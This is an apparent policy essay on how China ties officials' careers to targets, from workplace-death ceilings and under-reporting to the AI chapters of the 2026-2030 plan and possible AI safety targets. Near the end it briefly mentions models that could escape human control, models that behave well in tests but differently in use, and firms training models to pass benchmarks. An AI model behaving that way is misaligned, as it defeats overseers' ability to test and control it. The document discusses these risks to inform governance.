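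The official figures seem to have missed many deaths. For 2005 they imply 1.8 workplace deaths per 100,000 people, almost exactly the American rate, in a much poorer country with far more dangerous industries. In the AEA interview, Fisman says that a Chinese worker's risk of dying on the job was more than ten times an American's. If so, the official count left out most of the deaths. Year-end reclassification can't explain a gap that large. It looks more like year-round under-reporting, which would leave no break in the reported figures at the ceiling, just as the blue-sky test could not detect a city that lowered every reading.

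The official road death rate was also low, at 7.6 per 100,000 people, half the American rate. That comparison is less informative because Americans drove much more and the United States counts people who die up to 30 days after a crash.

An undercount of deaths would create a false decline only if it grew, for the same reason that a constant undercount of coal would not distort the cut in energy intensity. Some public-health researchers thought the undercount of traffic deaths was growing, and a 2011 article in *The Lancet* argued that misreporting had become worse since 2004.

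Other studies give the ceilings more credit. In *目标考核如何影响安全生产治理效果*, Jiang and Chai (2018) followed 30 provinces from 2001 to 2012 and found that safety improved significantly under target evaluation. They also coded the provinces' annual work reports and found that part of the improvement came from governments paying more attention to safety. They found no such effect from stronger promises in those reports. Chan and Gao treat the fall in deaths as evidence that the ceilings worked, but they also connect the ceilings with more dishonest reporting and note that very serious accidents continued to fluctuate.

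Fisman and Wang say they cannot rule out a real improvement in safety. They had no independent count of deaths and no reliable data on industrial output or safety spending. A province could have become much safer and then slightly lowered its reported deaths to be sure of meeting its ceiling. They also raise the possibility that low reported deaths were enough for the central government, if its aim was to limit public anger.

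The central government's behaviour partly contradicts that. In March 2007 the State Council issued a notice about investigating and punishing officials and firms that covered up accidents, but the government also punished people for the accidents themselves. Chan and Gao cite a Xinhua report that about 30,000 people received penalties for work accidents in 2009. Such penalties also give mine managers a reason to hide deaths.

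### What rival officials can see

Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, suggests that competition between officials can limit false reporting. Liu looks to the officials themselves for honest information, whereas researchers usually look to outsiders such as journalists. If the centre ranks officials against each other, each has an interest in stopping rivals from cheating, so they should report truthfully on whatever their rivals can easily observe, such as a crash on a main road. They can still misreport what their rivals can't easily observe, such as an accident in a mine that can shut its gates.

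To test this, Liu used a database of 13,350 fatal accidents between July 2000 and December 2005. National ceilings covered every province from 2004, but not all provinces added a death cap to their own safety management at the same time. Liu compared the change after 2004 in provinces that had added a cap with the change in provinces that did not add one before 2006.

| | Reported deaths | Reported accidents |
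|---|---|---|
| All sectors | -34% | -29% |
| Everything except roads | -42% | -41% |
| Roads | No clear change | No clear change |

These are changes relative to the provinces without a cap. The whole decline came from mines, factories and other places that rivals can't easily watch. Liu concludes that the cap led officials to hide deaths there, but that they reported road deaths honestly because hiding them risked exposure.

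The same pattern could arise without any lying. A local government can close a dangerous mine or make it install ventilation, but it has much less control over what drivers do, so a cap that really improved safety might do so first in mines. There is also slight evidence against one kind of lying. An accident with three deaths counts as severe, so officials could make it look less serious by reporting two. This would have reduced the number of three-death accidents and increased the number with two. In Liu's strictest comparison, three-death accidents fell by 44%, but two-death accidents did not increase and may have fallen as well, so either whole accidents were left out of the records or fewer took place.

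The road figures are a weak point. The database includes about 13,000 road deaths over five and a half years, when the official total for 2005 alone was 98,738. Its crashes killed an average of about five people, so it contains mostly the worst ones. Liu suggests that the missing data may not seriously bias the comparison, and that one could treat the database as a random sample if the gaps are random, but at least for roads they don't look random.

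The provincial estimate for roads is also very imprecise. It is consistent with a large rise or with a fall of up to 47%, which is more than the fall elsewhere. The contrast is clearer when Liu uses city data. Non-road deaths fell by 32% in the cities, and the margin of error for roads allows for a fall of at most about 10%. The results are weaker again with monthly provincial data, partly because more than half of the road figures are missing.

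Liu also checked whether the main result could be a coincidence by randomly choosing four provinces without a cap, treating them as if they had one, and repeating this 5,000 times. The estimated effects of these made-up caps centred on zero, as they should. This makes a flaw in the method less likely, but it can't rule out that the result came from some other change in the provinces that adopted the cap, such as a local campaign against small mines.

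Fisman and Wang also found a break at the ceiling for road deaths, and the seven-day rule applies specifically to them. That seems to conflict with Liu's claim that officials reported road accidents honestly. But a rival can notice a bus that has gone off a bridge much more easily than find out when a passenger died in hospital three weeks later. Competition may therefore keep officials honest about large crashes without revealing how they count deaths from small ones. It also would not prevent undercounting of deaths that all provinces prefer to undercount in the same way.

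Suttmeier lists other sources of information that China largely lacks, including an investigative press, independent unions, and insurers with the power to make careless firms pay. Each would give someone outside the government a reason to count the dead. Rival officials are a partial substitute at best, because they care only about cheating that affects their own ranking.

### Coal mines and well-connected firms

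Coal mining offers the strongest evidence that people actually became safer. In *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, Wright (2021) concludes that the official data are not fully reliable but could hardly hide a failure to improve. Mines have become dramatically safer since 2003, partly because China grew richer, the labour market changed and the industry's finances improved. Wright thinks state policy was central to how fast and how far deaths fell.

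State policy included much more than ceilings. The government also closed or merged small mines. By early 2019, large mines produced almost 80% of the country's coal, according to an official report that Wright cites. A death ceiling may have given local leaders a reason to cooperate with the closures, even though these reduced local jobs and revenue. The effects of the ceilings and the closures are very difficult to separate.

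Death rates in coal mines were also higher when local governments controlled the industry. Jia and Nie (2017) found this in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, which studied reforms that moved control down to local governments and others that moved it back up. They attribute the difference to collusion, in which a local regulator lets a mine ignore safety rules in exchange for some benefit. Ceilings leave local officials in charge but make leniency less attractive, because county leaders can now lose a promotion over deaths at a mine that supports the county's budget.

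Evidence from other firms suggests that this pressure had some effect. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compared workplace deaths at Chinese companies with and without politically connected executives. Workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. The pattern also held within companies as executives came and went, so it is not explained only by connected executives choosing to work in dangerous industries.

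Connections seem to have helped companies more before a fatal accident than after one. Connected companies received fewer reports of major safety violations than others in years without deaths, but just as many in years with a fatal accident. Inspectors had apparently been overlooking problems that would have been expensive to fix. After fatal accidents, connected companies' share prices fell and well-connected executives tended to leave.

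The difference in death rates between connected and unconnected companies was smaller in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting safety targets. This is better evidence for "No safety, no promotion" than the weak result on ceilings, because if the rules had only encouraged officials to lower the provincial total, there would be no obvious reason for deaths to fall most at connected companies. But those companies might also be the best at hiding deaths once their friends in government needed low figures, so false reporting could explain this result too.

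### After the ceilings

The ceilings lasted through two five-year plans. They were set as separate annual quotas, and accidental deaths were not among the binding targets in the 2006-2010 plan's main table. A 2011 State Council opinion reported a fall of about 10,000 deaths a year over 2006-2010. The work-safety plan for 2011-2015 instructed regions to include its goals in their own five-year plans and ordered evaluations of their progress.

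In 2016 the government dropped the national quotas without explaining why. Suttmeier suggests that numbers alone may not have captured the complexity of workplace safety. That December, the Party centre and the State Council issued an opinion on safety reform that made preventing the most serious accidents the main priority. They admitted that these accidents were still frequent. In a notice the same month, the Work Safety Commission made carrying out the opinion an important part of how it inspected and assessed lower governments. Officials would now have to show that they had taken the required measures.

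The plans kept numerical targets after the national quotas ended in 2016. The State Council (2017) set a goal of 10% fewer accidents and 10% fewer deaths by 2020, compared with 2015. That is about 2% a year, much slower than the 8% a year that provinces had reported under the ceilings. Local vetoes also survived. Laiwu's score sheet for township leaders still listed workplace safety as a one-vote veto in 2017.

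Anhui, a coal-producing province, found that assessing safety measures also had drawbacks. Its 2016 rules for evaluating safety work focused on whether officials had followed procedures and carried out their duties. These rules replaced a target that people could meet by altering figures, but people could meet the new requirements by completing paperwork. In 2020 the province's emergency management department said the rules paid too little attention to results, and the province partly returned to its earlier approach by revising them to control accidents more strictly.

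Responsibility for safety has also become broader. The government merged safety duties from 11 departments into a new Ministry of Emergency Management. The national safety plan for 2021-2025 describes a system in which Party and government leaders answer for safety together, whereas Party secretaries could once have left accidents to the governor or mayor. The Work Safety Law, revised in 2021, requires governments at county level and above to write work-safety plans that follow the general development plan.

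The 2026-2030 outline promises to curb serious accidents but sets no binding number for them. Specialised and local plans set the details. In June 2026 Huainan, a city in Anhui, was on the fifth draft of its emergency management plan, which refers to a new national plan for the emergency system and aims to shift effort towards prevention. Safety still affects officials' careers to some degree. In a central district of Chongqing, 重庆解放碑中央商务区管理委员会's *2026年全区安全生产和防灾减灾救灾工作要点* (2026) makes leaders' safety work an "important reference" for annual evaluation and promotion, the same phrase that the planning law and the carbon assessment use. The document aims to control the total number of accidents and prevent larger ones, but it states these aims without a ceiling.

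Official figures have continued to improve. *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (Jiang, 2026) reports more than 18,000 deaths in over 19,800 accidents in 2025, with deaths down 7% from the year before. Nine major accidents killed 129 people. These totals aren't comparable with those from the ceiling years, which included nearly 100,000 road deaths in 2005 alone. Researchers also can't repeat Fisman and Wang's test on the new figures, because there are no longer any published provincial ceilings.

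## What China's plans ask of officials on AI

The 2026-2030 plan sets no binding or numerical target for AI safety. It covers AI risks in more detail than the previous plan, and officials already have some related duties, mainly for cybersecurity. But the best-known numbers in China's AI policy are about how widely people use the technology. Local governments have responded to the push for AI partly by building computing centres, many of which have stood idle.

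### The AI chapters

In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert responses, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Most of the detail on AI is in chapters 12 to 14, which the EUCLERA translation includes in full.

Chapter 12 covers the computing power, algorithms and data that AI needs. Planners want more efficient ways to train and run models, and they encourage work on robots and on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). They also promise a system for evaluating what models can do.

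The same chapter calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's close reading of the text, this is the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. The Chinese phrase can also mean "artificial general intelligence", which in English usually refers to a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, but it doesn't necessarily have the same associations. The plan gives no date or budget for this work, and the next sentence also supports models for particular industries. Researchers can take the passage as permission to work on general AI, but it sets no specific target for a governor to meet.

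Chapter 13 is about using AI across the economy and government, under an initiative called "AI+" or "AI Plus". Its examples include forecasting the output of power plants, breeding crops, tutoring pupils and helping local clinics with diagnosis. Under the plan, government offices should adopt large language models "in a safe, prudent, and orderly manner". Some of the passages that mention safety are about using AI against dangers such as workplace accidents and natural disasters, not about risks from AI itself.

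The chapter also includes a promise to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. By July 2026, experts in a later DigiChina forum were discussing its establishment in Shanghai. The central government could establish the organization itself, without persuading thousands of local officials.

Chapter 14 covers the risks of AI. It promises:

- stronger systems for registering algorithms, making them transparent and assessing their security
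- different levels of control for different uses of a technology
- work on rules for the rights and liabilities of developers, operators and users
- risk management over the whole life of an AI system
- security monitoring, early warning and emergency response

The only abuses the chapter names are misuse of data, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The newsletter calls these a narrow subset of the possible risks, and traces the language on monitoring and emergencies to remarks Xi Jinping made to the Politburo in April 2025. Its headline says AI safety has entered a five-year plan "for the first time". This is slightly exaggerated, because the previous plan briefly mentioned AI safety technology, as the newsletter's own text acknowledges.

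### No number and nobody named

The indicator closest to AI in the plan's main table is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which rises when those industries grow, whether or not their products are safe. The outline also has many numbers outside the table, such as a 10% cut in water use per unit of GDP, but chapters 12 to 14 contain no numerical goals. When the head of the NDRC discussed AI at a press conference in March, the figure he gave was a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

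Officials can be held accountable for an area even if it has no numerical target. The table compares what the plan says about AI with what it says about three other kinds of safety.

| Area | Number in the plan | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Food supply | Grain capacity of about 725 million tonnes (binding) | Party and government leaders jointly |
| Workplace safety | None | Party and government leaders jointly; whoever manages an industry or a business must also manage its safety |
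| Food and medicines | None | Industry regulators, local governments and firms |
| AI risks | None | Nobody named |

The plan encourages the use of AI health assistants. But if one at a county hospital gave advice that killed a patient, the plan doesn't specify whether the health bureau, the hospital, the local internet regulator or the company was responsible for preventing the death. After a mine explosion, by contrast, the county's Party secretary and mining regulators would know that inspectors were going to investigate them.

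Under Chapter 62, on carrying out the plan, regions and departments must divide up binding indicators and tasks in public services, the environment and "security safeguards", and assign responsibility for each. For industrial development, they only have to create favourable conditions. The promises on AI risk could belong under either heading, because they are about security but appear in the part of the plan on the digital economy. A ministry could probably find grounds in the text to hold provinces to them, but it could also treat them as encouragement.

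There are good reasons for not setting a number yet. Unlike grain, which planners can count in tonnes, AI safety has no agreed unit, and the technology will change a great deal before 2030. According to the newsletter, it is sensible for a five-year document to describe general mechanisms instead of specific risks. The plan's chapter on new industries also favours "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina forum that this means letting a technology develop and stepping in quickly once concrete risks emerge. Regulators who work this way don't know five years ahead what they will need to measure, but the plan could still have named who should step in.

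Other documents from March 2026 went a little further. In its report to the legislature, the NDRC promised faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI risks. The annual government work report called for better AI governance for the first time. The legislature's standing committee promised only more research on AI legislation, so a comprehensive AI law seemed unlikely soon, according to the newsletter. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, made the most concrete proposal, for an emergency system involving several departments, with regular drills that would force them to decide in advance who does what.

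### What the 90% measures

The numbers come from the AI Plus policy, which the State Council (2025) released on 26 August 2025. Its goal is for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart devices include AI-enabled phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. Press reports sometimes misdescribe the 2030 goal as AI in 90% of the economy.

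The text doesn't specify what the 90% is a percentage of. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* reads the 70% as a share of China's population, while the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on measuring penetration. The list of things to count is also open-ended in a second translation of the State Council text, which refers to "applications such as" devices and agents.

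The choice of measure could determine whether a city reaches 90%. In a hypothetical city, 92% of the phones sold this year have AI functions, 60% of adults own a device that counts, and 35% of firms use an AI agent. Officials could truthfully report any of these figures. They could reach 90% on the first measure without doing anything, because phone makers are adding AI functions anyway.

*China's next five-year bet on AI* (Arcesati) describes the percentages as aspirations, not performance targets that officials could act on. The leadership uses them to signal where it wants officials and firms to put their effort. Arcesati suggests that output per worker would be a better measure of success than the number of robots in use. That seems right, although output per worker also depends on much besides AI.

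The AI Plus policy has no comparable numbers for safety. It promises to improve security assessments and to guard against opaque models, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and biased algorithms. It also calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, in wording much like that of the later five-year plan. It promises "fault tolerance" for people trying out new applications, meaning that some failures should go unpunished.

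A later policy for manufacturing follows the same pattern. Its goals, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, include choosing 1,000 model enterprises, but for safety they offer only a promise to "comprehensively enhance" governance. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents.)

Responsibility for AI Plus is also loosely assigned. The NDRC coordinates the initiative, and "all regions and departments" must carry it out in ways that suit local conditions. No province has its own share of the 90% target, so none can be held responsible for missing it. This makes the target much weaker than the energy targets. It still matters, because a county leader who wants to please city officials can see from it that the leadership wants more AI.

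### Idle computing centres

Local governments began acting on such signals well before AI Plus. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national scheme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, under which China is building eight computing hubs and ten large data-centre clusters. The scheme aims to process data from the crowded east in western regions, where electricity is cheaper. Many local governments then encouraged projects of their own.

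TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* reports that more than 500 data centre projects were announced and at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024. State and private investors had expected demand for renting AI chips to keep growing, but it fell. Local publications reported that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* reports that many centres were running at 20 to 30% of capacity.

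These estimates are rough and may all come from the same few local reports. Demand for AI has also grown since then. But the problem seems to have lasted. In May 2026, The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* still described many data centres as idle, and blamed competition between governments and speculative building.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators, often without considering the local power grid or whether anyone needed the computing power. A data centre counts towards a capacity target from the day it opens, even if nobody ever uses it.

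A data centre, like an industrial park, suits leaders who will soon move on. It would presumably count as both construction and investment on a score sheet like Laiwu's, and the leader who opened it may be gone before anyone knows whether it will find customers.

Sixth Tone reported that a new data centre in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, was giving local technology firms free vouchers for computing time. Vouchers may help small firms that couldn't otherwise afford it. They also make a centre look busier than it would if everyone had to pay, which could help an official hide a bad investment.

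Xi criticised this kind of copying at a meeting on cities in July 2025. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, referring to AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. The *People's Daily* printed the remark on its front page, and Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) links it to worries about falling prices and trade tensions.

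Less than six weeks later, the State Council released AI Plus and told every region to carry it out. The two messages are compatible in principle, since a province can use AI in its hospitals and factories without trying to become a centre of the AI industry. But local leaders may find it hard to tell the difference, and a new computing centre is easier to show to a visiting superior than better hospital software. Before the new plan's adoption, Arcesati observed that local governments short of cash were joining AI Plus.

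The centre has since tried to take back control over where computing capacity goes, which is how Schaefer reads the plan's call for "orderly" construction. The plan also calls for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and chapter 62 makes provinces responsible for checking that city and county plans for major industries and infrastructure fit national priorities. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* describes work on a network that would sell unused capacity to buyers elsewhere. The main obstacles to the network are long-distance delays and incompatible hardware.

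Selling the surplus would recover some of the money already spent, but it could also encourage more overbuilding if local leaders come to expect that they can find customers through the network for whatever they build. Tighter approval of new centres would avoid that problem, but it would rely more on planners' forecasts of demand, which were wrong in 2023.

### Who already answers for safety

The Party has told particular officials that they will answer for cybersecurity failures, which it hasn't yet done for AI. Its cybersecurity rules took effect in 2017 but became public only in 2021. Mai reports in *How Xi Jinping looks to the Communist Party to plug cybersecurity gaps* that the rules list six kinds of failure for which officials should be punished. The first is an attack on Party, government or major news websites that spreads "reactionary messages", when officials don't deal with it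 or report it in time. Others include attacks that take major websites down for more than six hours, and leaks of state secrets or of geographic and population data.

Two universities' rules show how this duty reaches individuals. Xihua University's 2022 rules give its Party committee the main responsibility. The Party secretary and the president are both "first responsible persons", and the leader in charge of cybersecurity is directly responsible. Each department's heads have the same duties within their department. Results from cybersecurity checks are an important part of leaders' evaluations. Harbin Engineering University's 2023 rules make only the Party secretary the first responsible person.

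The Party has therefore tied a kind of safety to officials' careers without a yearly numerical target. A list of serious failures has no ceiling that officials can aim to finish just below. It does have thresholds, so officials can avoid trouble if a website is restored after five hours and fifty minutes, just short of the limit. Officials also have reason to hide some failures. A major website outage is obvious to everyone, but a data leak may stay secret for years, and reporting it promptly means admitting to something that could bring punishment.

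These rules cover only some of the harm that AI could do. If hackers used an AI model to deface a city's website and officials were slow to respond, the city's Party secretary could face punishment. But if a company in that city had released the model, and hackers used it against a small business in another province, the secretary would not be responsible for any of the failures Mai describes. The rules protect networks and the Party's control of information, and they date from before chatbots were widely used. Lawmakers did add language on AI safety to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, as the newsletter notes. The amended law, which CSET has translated, also puts cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership.

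Companies bear the main duty for the models themselves. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, companies do both before release. The rules also make the company responsible for what its service produces, but place no equivalent duty on local Party leaders. Under AI Plus, the government promises to "optimize" the assessment and filing systems, which could mean stricter checks, faster approval or both.

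Since 20 August 2026, companies and other organisations that handle important data have also had to assess the risks every year under new measures, while those with ordinary data should do so at least every three years, according to China Daily. The measures set out responsibilities for regulators and for outside firms that carry out assessments. As with China's air monitors, the reliability of the assessments will depend heavily on who pays those firms and what else they sell.

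The government is also in the early stages of building a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help in July 2026. The centre said existing frameworks were not good enough and industry needed a standard testing platform to help it comply with the rules.

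The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories and test models on six dimensions:

- content safety
- value alignment
- robustness
- fairness
- privacy protection
- trustworthiness

Testers will combine human oversight with automated methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks it. They will measure how often models hallucinate or leak data, and how well the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

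None of the six dimensions specifically covers dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to break into computers, or whether people can keep control of a model. The industry minister stressed human control in March, so value alignment or some of the 31 risks may cover it. Companies that help build the tests will bring expertise the ministry may lack, but they could also learn what the tests contain and train their models to pass.

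The benchmark could give China its first common set of safety scores for AI models. For now, those scores would measure companies' products. They would affect a mayor's career only if the Party included them in its evaluations of local leaders.

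## How a binding AI safety target would be likely to work

No government seems to have tied officials' careers to a target for severe AI risks, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a model that its operators can no longer control. Any forecast of how such a target would work therefore has to draw on other fields, mainly energy, pollution and accidental deaths, and AI may turn out differently. The closest example is Chongqing, a south-western city with the rank of a province, which made two AI safety indicators binding in July 2026. But they concern illegal and unacceptable content, and there are no results yet.

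### Chongqing's targets and other proposals

Chongqing's AI development plan for 2026-2030 has 13 indicators. Eleven are anticipatory goals for growth and adoption, such as increasing the number of AI companies from 392 to 1,000 and computing power fivefold. The other two are binding and require that illegal information make up no more than 5% of training data by 2030, and that at least 90% of model output pass a content check.

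If models did as well in everyday use as in the check, a chatbot that answered a million questions a day could meet a 90% pass-rate target while giving 100,000 unacceptable answers. A simple pass rate also counts every failure equally, so an offensive joke lowers the score as much as working instructions for a cyberattack. A model could score perfectly on both of Chongqing's indicators and still escape human control. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the security company Qi-Anxin, warned in March 2026 that AI with "superhuman" abilities could do so.

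The plan names no department or district as responsible for either indicator, so it isn't clear who would be held accountable if a target were missed. It also gives no 2025 figures, so nobody can tell how much improvement the targets require. A note below the table describes all 13 indicators as only guidance and "policy reference". The note is probably meant mainly to reassure companies that the industry targets won't limit how many can enter the market, but it makes no exception for the binding indicators. The city does promise a mid-term and a final evaluation.

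A consultation draft from Chongqing's planners was stricter than the final plan. It would have required developers to build an off-switch and readable logs into highly autonomous agents, brought in outside evaluators, and let ethics reviewers veto a service for problems such as discrimination. It also had a third binding target, for replacing foreign AI hardware and software with Chinese products, which has more to do with self-reliance than with safety. The final plan drops all of this and promises only to explore safe limits for such agents and to build a "circuit breaker" for emergencies. Some of the cuts may be ordinary editing, since the final text is much shorter, but the off-switch had more to do with severe risks than either of the binding targets that remained.

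Other proposals concern money. Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says* reports a suggestion by Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, that AI developers should put a tenth of their funds into studying risk. Zhang also helped to found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In a statement from Oxford, IDAIS (2023) called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. The two proposals measure spending slightly differently, but the gap between their figures suggests that nobody has a firm basis for choosing a number.

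Weng Chunlu is a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) starts from the worst case, an "AI Chernobyl", and argues that existing controls pay too little attention to who creates a risk and to its long-term effects. The remedies include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Together with the emergency drills that the former minister Miao Wei wants, these measures come closest to a target for how well a government is prepared.

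### Five possible targets

The table compares five targets that planners could put on a local leader's score sheet.

| Target | Who would measure it | Does it track the risk? | Does it pay off within three or four years? | Cheapest way to meet it without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on reported AI incidents | Local regulators, from companies' reports | Poorly, because the count depends on willingness to report | Yes, at once | Leave incidents out, or record them as ordinary software faults |
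| A share of models passing a state test | A central testing centre | Partly, for the risks in the test | Yes, once models pass | Train models on similar questions, or register many harmless models |
| A share of AI spending devoted to safety | Companies' accountants and the statistics bureau | Weakly, because money may achieve little | Yes, every budget year | Relabel existing work as safety |
| Inspection and emergency capacity | Inspectors from the level above, through surprise drills | Partly, since it shows how well officials can find and contain a problem | Mostly, since a team takes a year or two to train | List staff who really do other jobs, or rehearse a known drill |
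| A veto after a major accident | Central investigators | Closely after an accident, hardly at all before one | Rarely, because most leaders move on before an accident | Take no precautions and count on luck |

A city can easily raise the share of its models that pass a test without making the dangerous ones safer. Suppose the target is 90% and eight of a city's ten models pass. If local companies register ten simple customer-service chatbots built on a model that has already passed, and these pass too, the city meets its target with 18 out of 20. The two models that failed are still in use. Weighting each model by its number of users or by its abilities would make this harder.

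A pass-rate target is also hard to apply when few services are tested. According to Chongqing's draft, only seven generative AI services in the city had completed their filing with regulators. If one of the seven failed, the pass rate would be 86%, so a 90% target would require all seven to pass. Regulators may want that, but one failing model could then decide the city's result, and the city's leaders would have good reason to argue with the testers.

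A spending target would at least pay for people and equipment, but a company could meet it by relabelling existing costs. Suppose a company spends 40 million yuan of its 1 billion yuan AI research budget on safety and must reach 10%. It could spend another 60 million on hiring researchers, or it could move its content moderators and some of its lawyers into the safety budget. District officials in Jiuquan did something similar when they labelled a landscaping project as flood control. An auditor can catch crude relabelling, but there is no agreed line between making a model safer and making it more useful, and some work, such as training a medical chatbot to give fewer wrong answers, does both.

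Capacity looks like the most promising of the five. A county leader who trains a response team in her first year can show it to her superiors in her second, and her successor inherits it. The danger is that the capacity will exist only on paper, as Anhui found when it judged officials on whether they had followed safety procedures. The best protection is to test it without warning. An inspector could call a city's duty officer at two in the morning, report that a hospital's diagnostic system is giving dangerous advice, and time how long it takes to find someone with the authority to switch it off. A city that passes would probably handle an accident better, though the test shows little about how likely an accident is.

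### Five years without a disaster

Judging leaders by disasters themselves seems the most direct approach, but disasters are too rare for that. If the chance of a disaster is p each year, and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A place with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one (0.99⁵), and a place with a 5% chance each year still has a 77% chance.

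| Yearly chance of disaster | No disaster in a four-year posting | No disaster in a five-year plan | No disaster in four plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| 5% | 81% | 77% | 36% |
| 10% | 66% | 59% | 12% |

A clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an evaluator thinks a city is equally likely to have a yearly risk of 1% or 5%. The chance of five clean years is 95.1% at the lower risk and 77.4% at the higher, so five clean years raise the probability that the city's risk is 1% only from 50% to 55%. Twenty clean years raise it to about 70%. To rule out a yearly risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need about 300 clean years.

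Combining the provinces' records would help the central government a little. If each of 31 provinces had an independent 1% risk of a disaster every year, there would be a 79% chance of at least one during a five-year plan, so a clean national record would be mildly reassuring. But the central government still couldn't tell which provinces were careless. The provinces' risks also aren't independent, because many provinces use the same models, and one flaw could cause failures across the country in the same week.

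Neglect is tempting for an individual leader because she will probably get through her posting without a disaster anyway. If she lets the yearly risk in her city rise from 1% to 5%, the chance of a disaster during a four-year posting rises from 4% to 19%. Four out of five leaders this negligent would leave with a clean record, and about one in 25 careful leaders would be blamed for bad luck.

A veto after a major accident still gives leaders some reason to prevent one, because an extra 15% chance of a ruined career would worry most people. It gives them much less reason to aim for very high safety. Reducing the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% would make a disaster ten times less likely, but it would improve the leader's own career prospects by less than four percentage points. She would probably build a new industrial park instead if the necessary safety equipment cost as much.

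This was less of a problem for death ceilings. The average province recorded nearly 3,000 accidental deaths a year, so a change in real safety could show up in the total. To get similarly large numbers for AI, planners could count small incidents, such as data leaks, wrong medical advice and agents that delete files they shouldn't.

Small incidents are frequent enough to count, but only if people report them. Suppose City A has 50 incidents and reports 80% of them, while City B has 100 and reports 30%. If the target is at most 35 reported incidents, City A fails with 40 and City B passes with 30, even though City A is safer and more honest. Small incidents may also have different causes from large ones. Frequent dosing errors by a hospital chatbot are a problem in themselves, but they are little evidence of whether criminals could use another model to attack the electricity grid.

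### How well tests measure danger

Some of the bodies that would have to measure AI safety in China admit that they can't yet do it well. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that defences are still exploratory, safety testing is getting harder, and traditional management is hard to adapt to AI.

The NDRC and the market regulator reached a similar view. Huanqiu's *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* (2026) describes their joint guidelines on metrology (the science of measurement) for AI, which aim to solve the problem that AI can't be measured accurately. The guidelines call for national research centres, standard test data, and ways to monitor what happens inside an AI system, so that results are measurable, comparable and traceable. The NDRC would be an obvious choice to assess provinces on AI, since it already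 assesses them on carbon. If it introduced a binding target now, it would be scoring governors before it had the instruments it says it needs. China spent years building its carbon data before it judged provinces on total emissions.

Researchers don't yet agree on what to measure either. Li Zewei, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing propose a preliminary set of indicators in *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究*. The indicators cover how faithful a system's output is, how far the technology has spread, how readily users accept its answers, and how well the government manages it. When the three researchers tried the framework on AI assistance for doctors, informal use stood out as a risk. A state test of models would miss this risk, because a model can pass every test and still do harm if doctors use it for decisions without the hospital's approval.

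The benchmark that an industry ministry centre began building in July 2026 is more practical, and Chen reports that it will include stress tests. It will probably be good at finding common faults, such as leaking personal data. Its results will be less reliable for rare and severe harm, partly because testers can't safely test a real attack on a power station and have to use a substitute. A model might also behave well in the test and differently in use. Regulators have seen a similar problem when cities sprayed water near air sensors to improve the readings.

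Even simple counts can change between a draft plan and the final one. Chongqing's draft gave the number of AI companies in the city in 2025 as 89, and the final plan gave 392. The number of high-quality data sets for the same year fell from 340 to 85. Officials presumably changed the definitions, perhaps for good reasons. But a safe model is far harder to define than a company, so a target for safe models would leave much more room for this sort of adjustment.

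Tests are still useful, because a model that fails a basic one is probably unsafe. But a model may pass and still be unsafe, so tests work better as a minimum condition for release than as a way of ranking mayors.

### Longer horizons or better concealment

The best argument for a binding target is that it can outlast the people who first have to meet it, as the energy intensity target did. If an AI safety target lasted as long, engineers at a testing centre or the head of computing at a hospital would have a reason to learn skills that take years to acquire. The target would also create jobs and statistics, much as the energy target created jobs for data auditors in the provinces.

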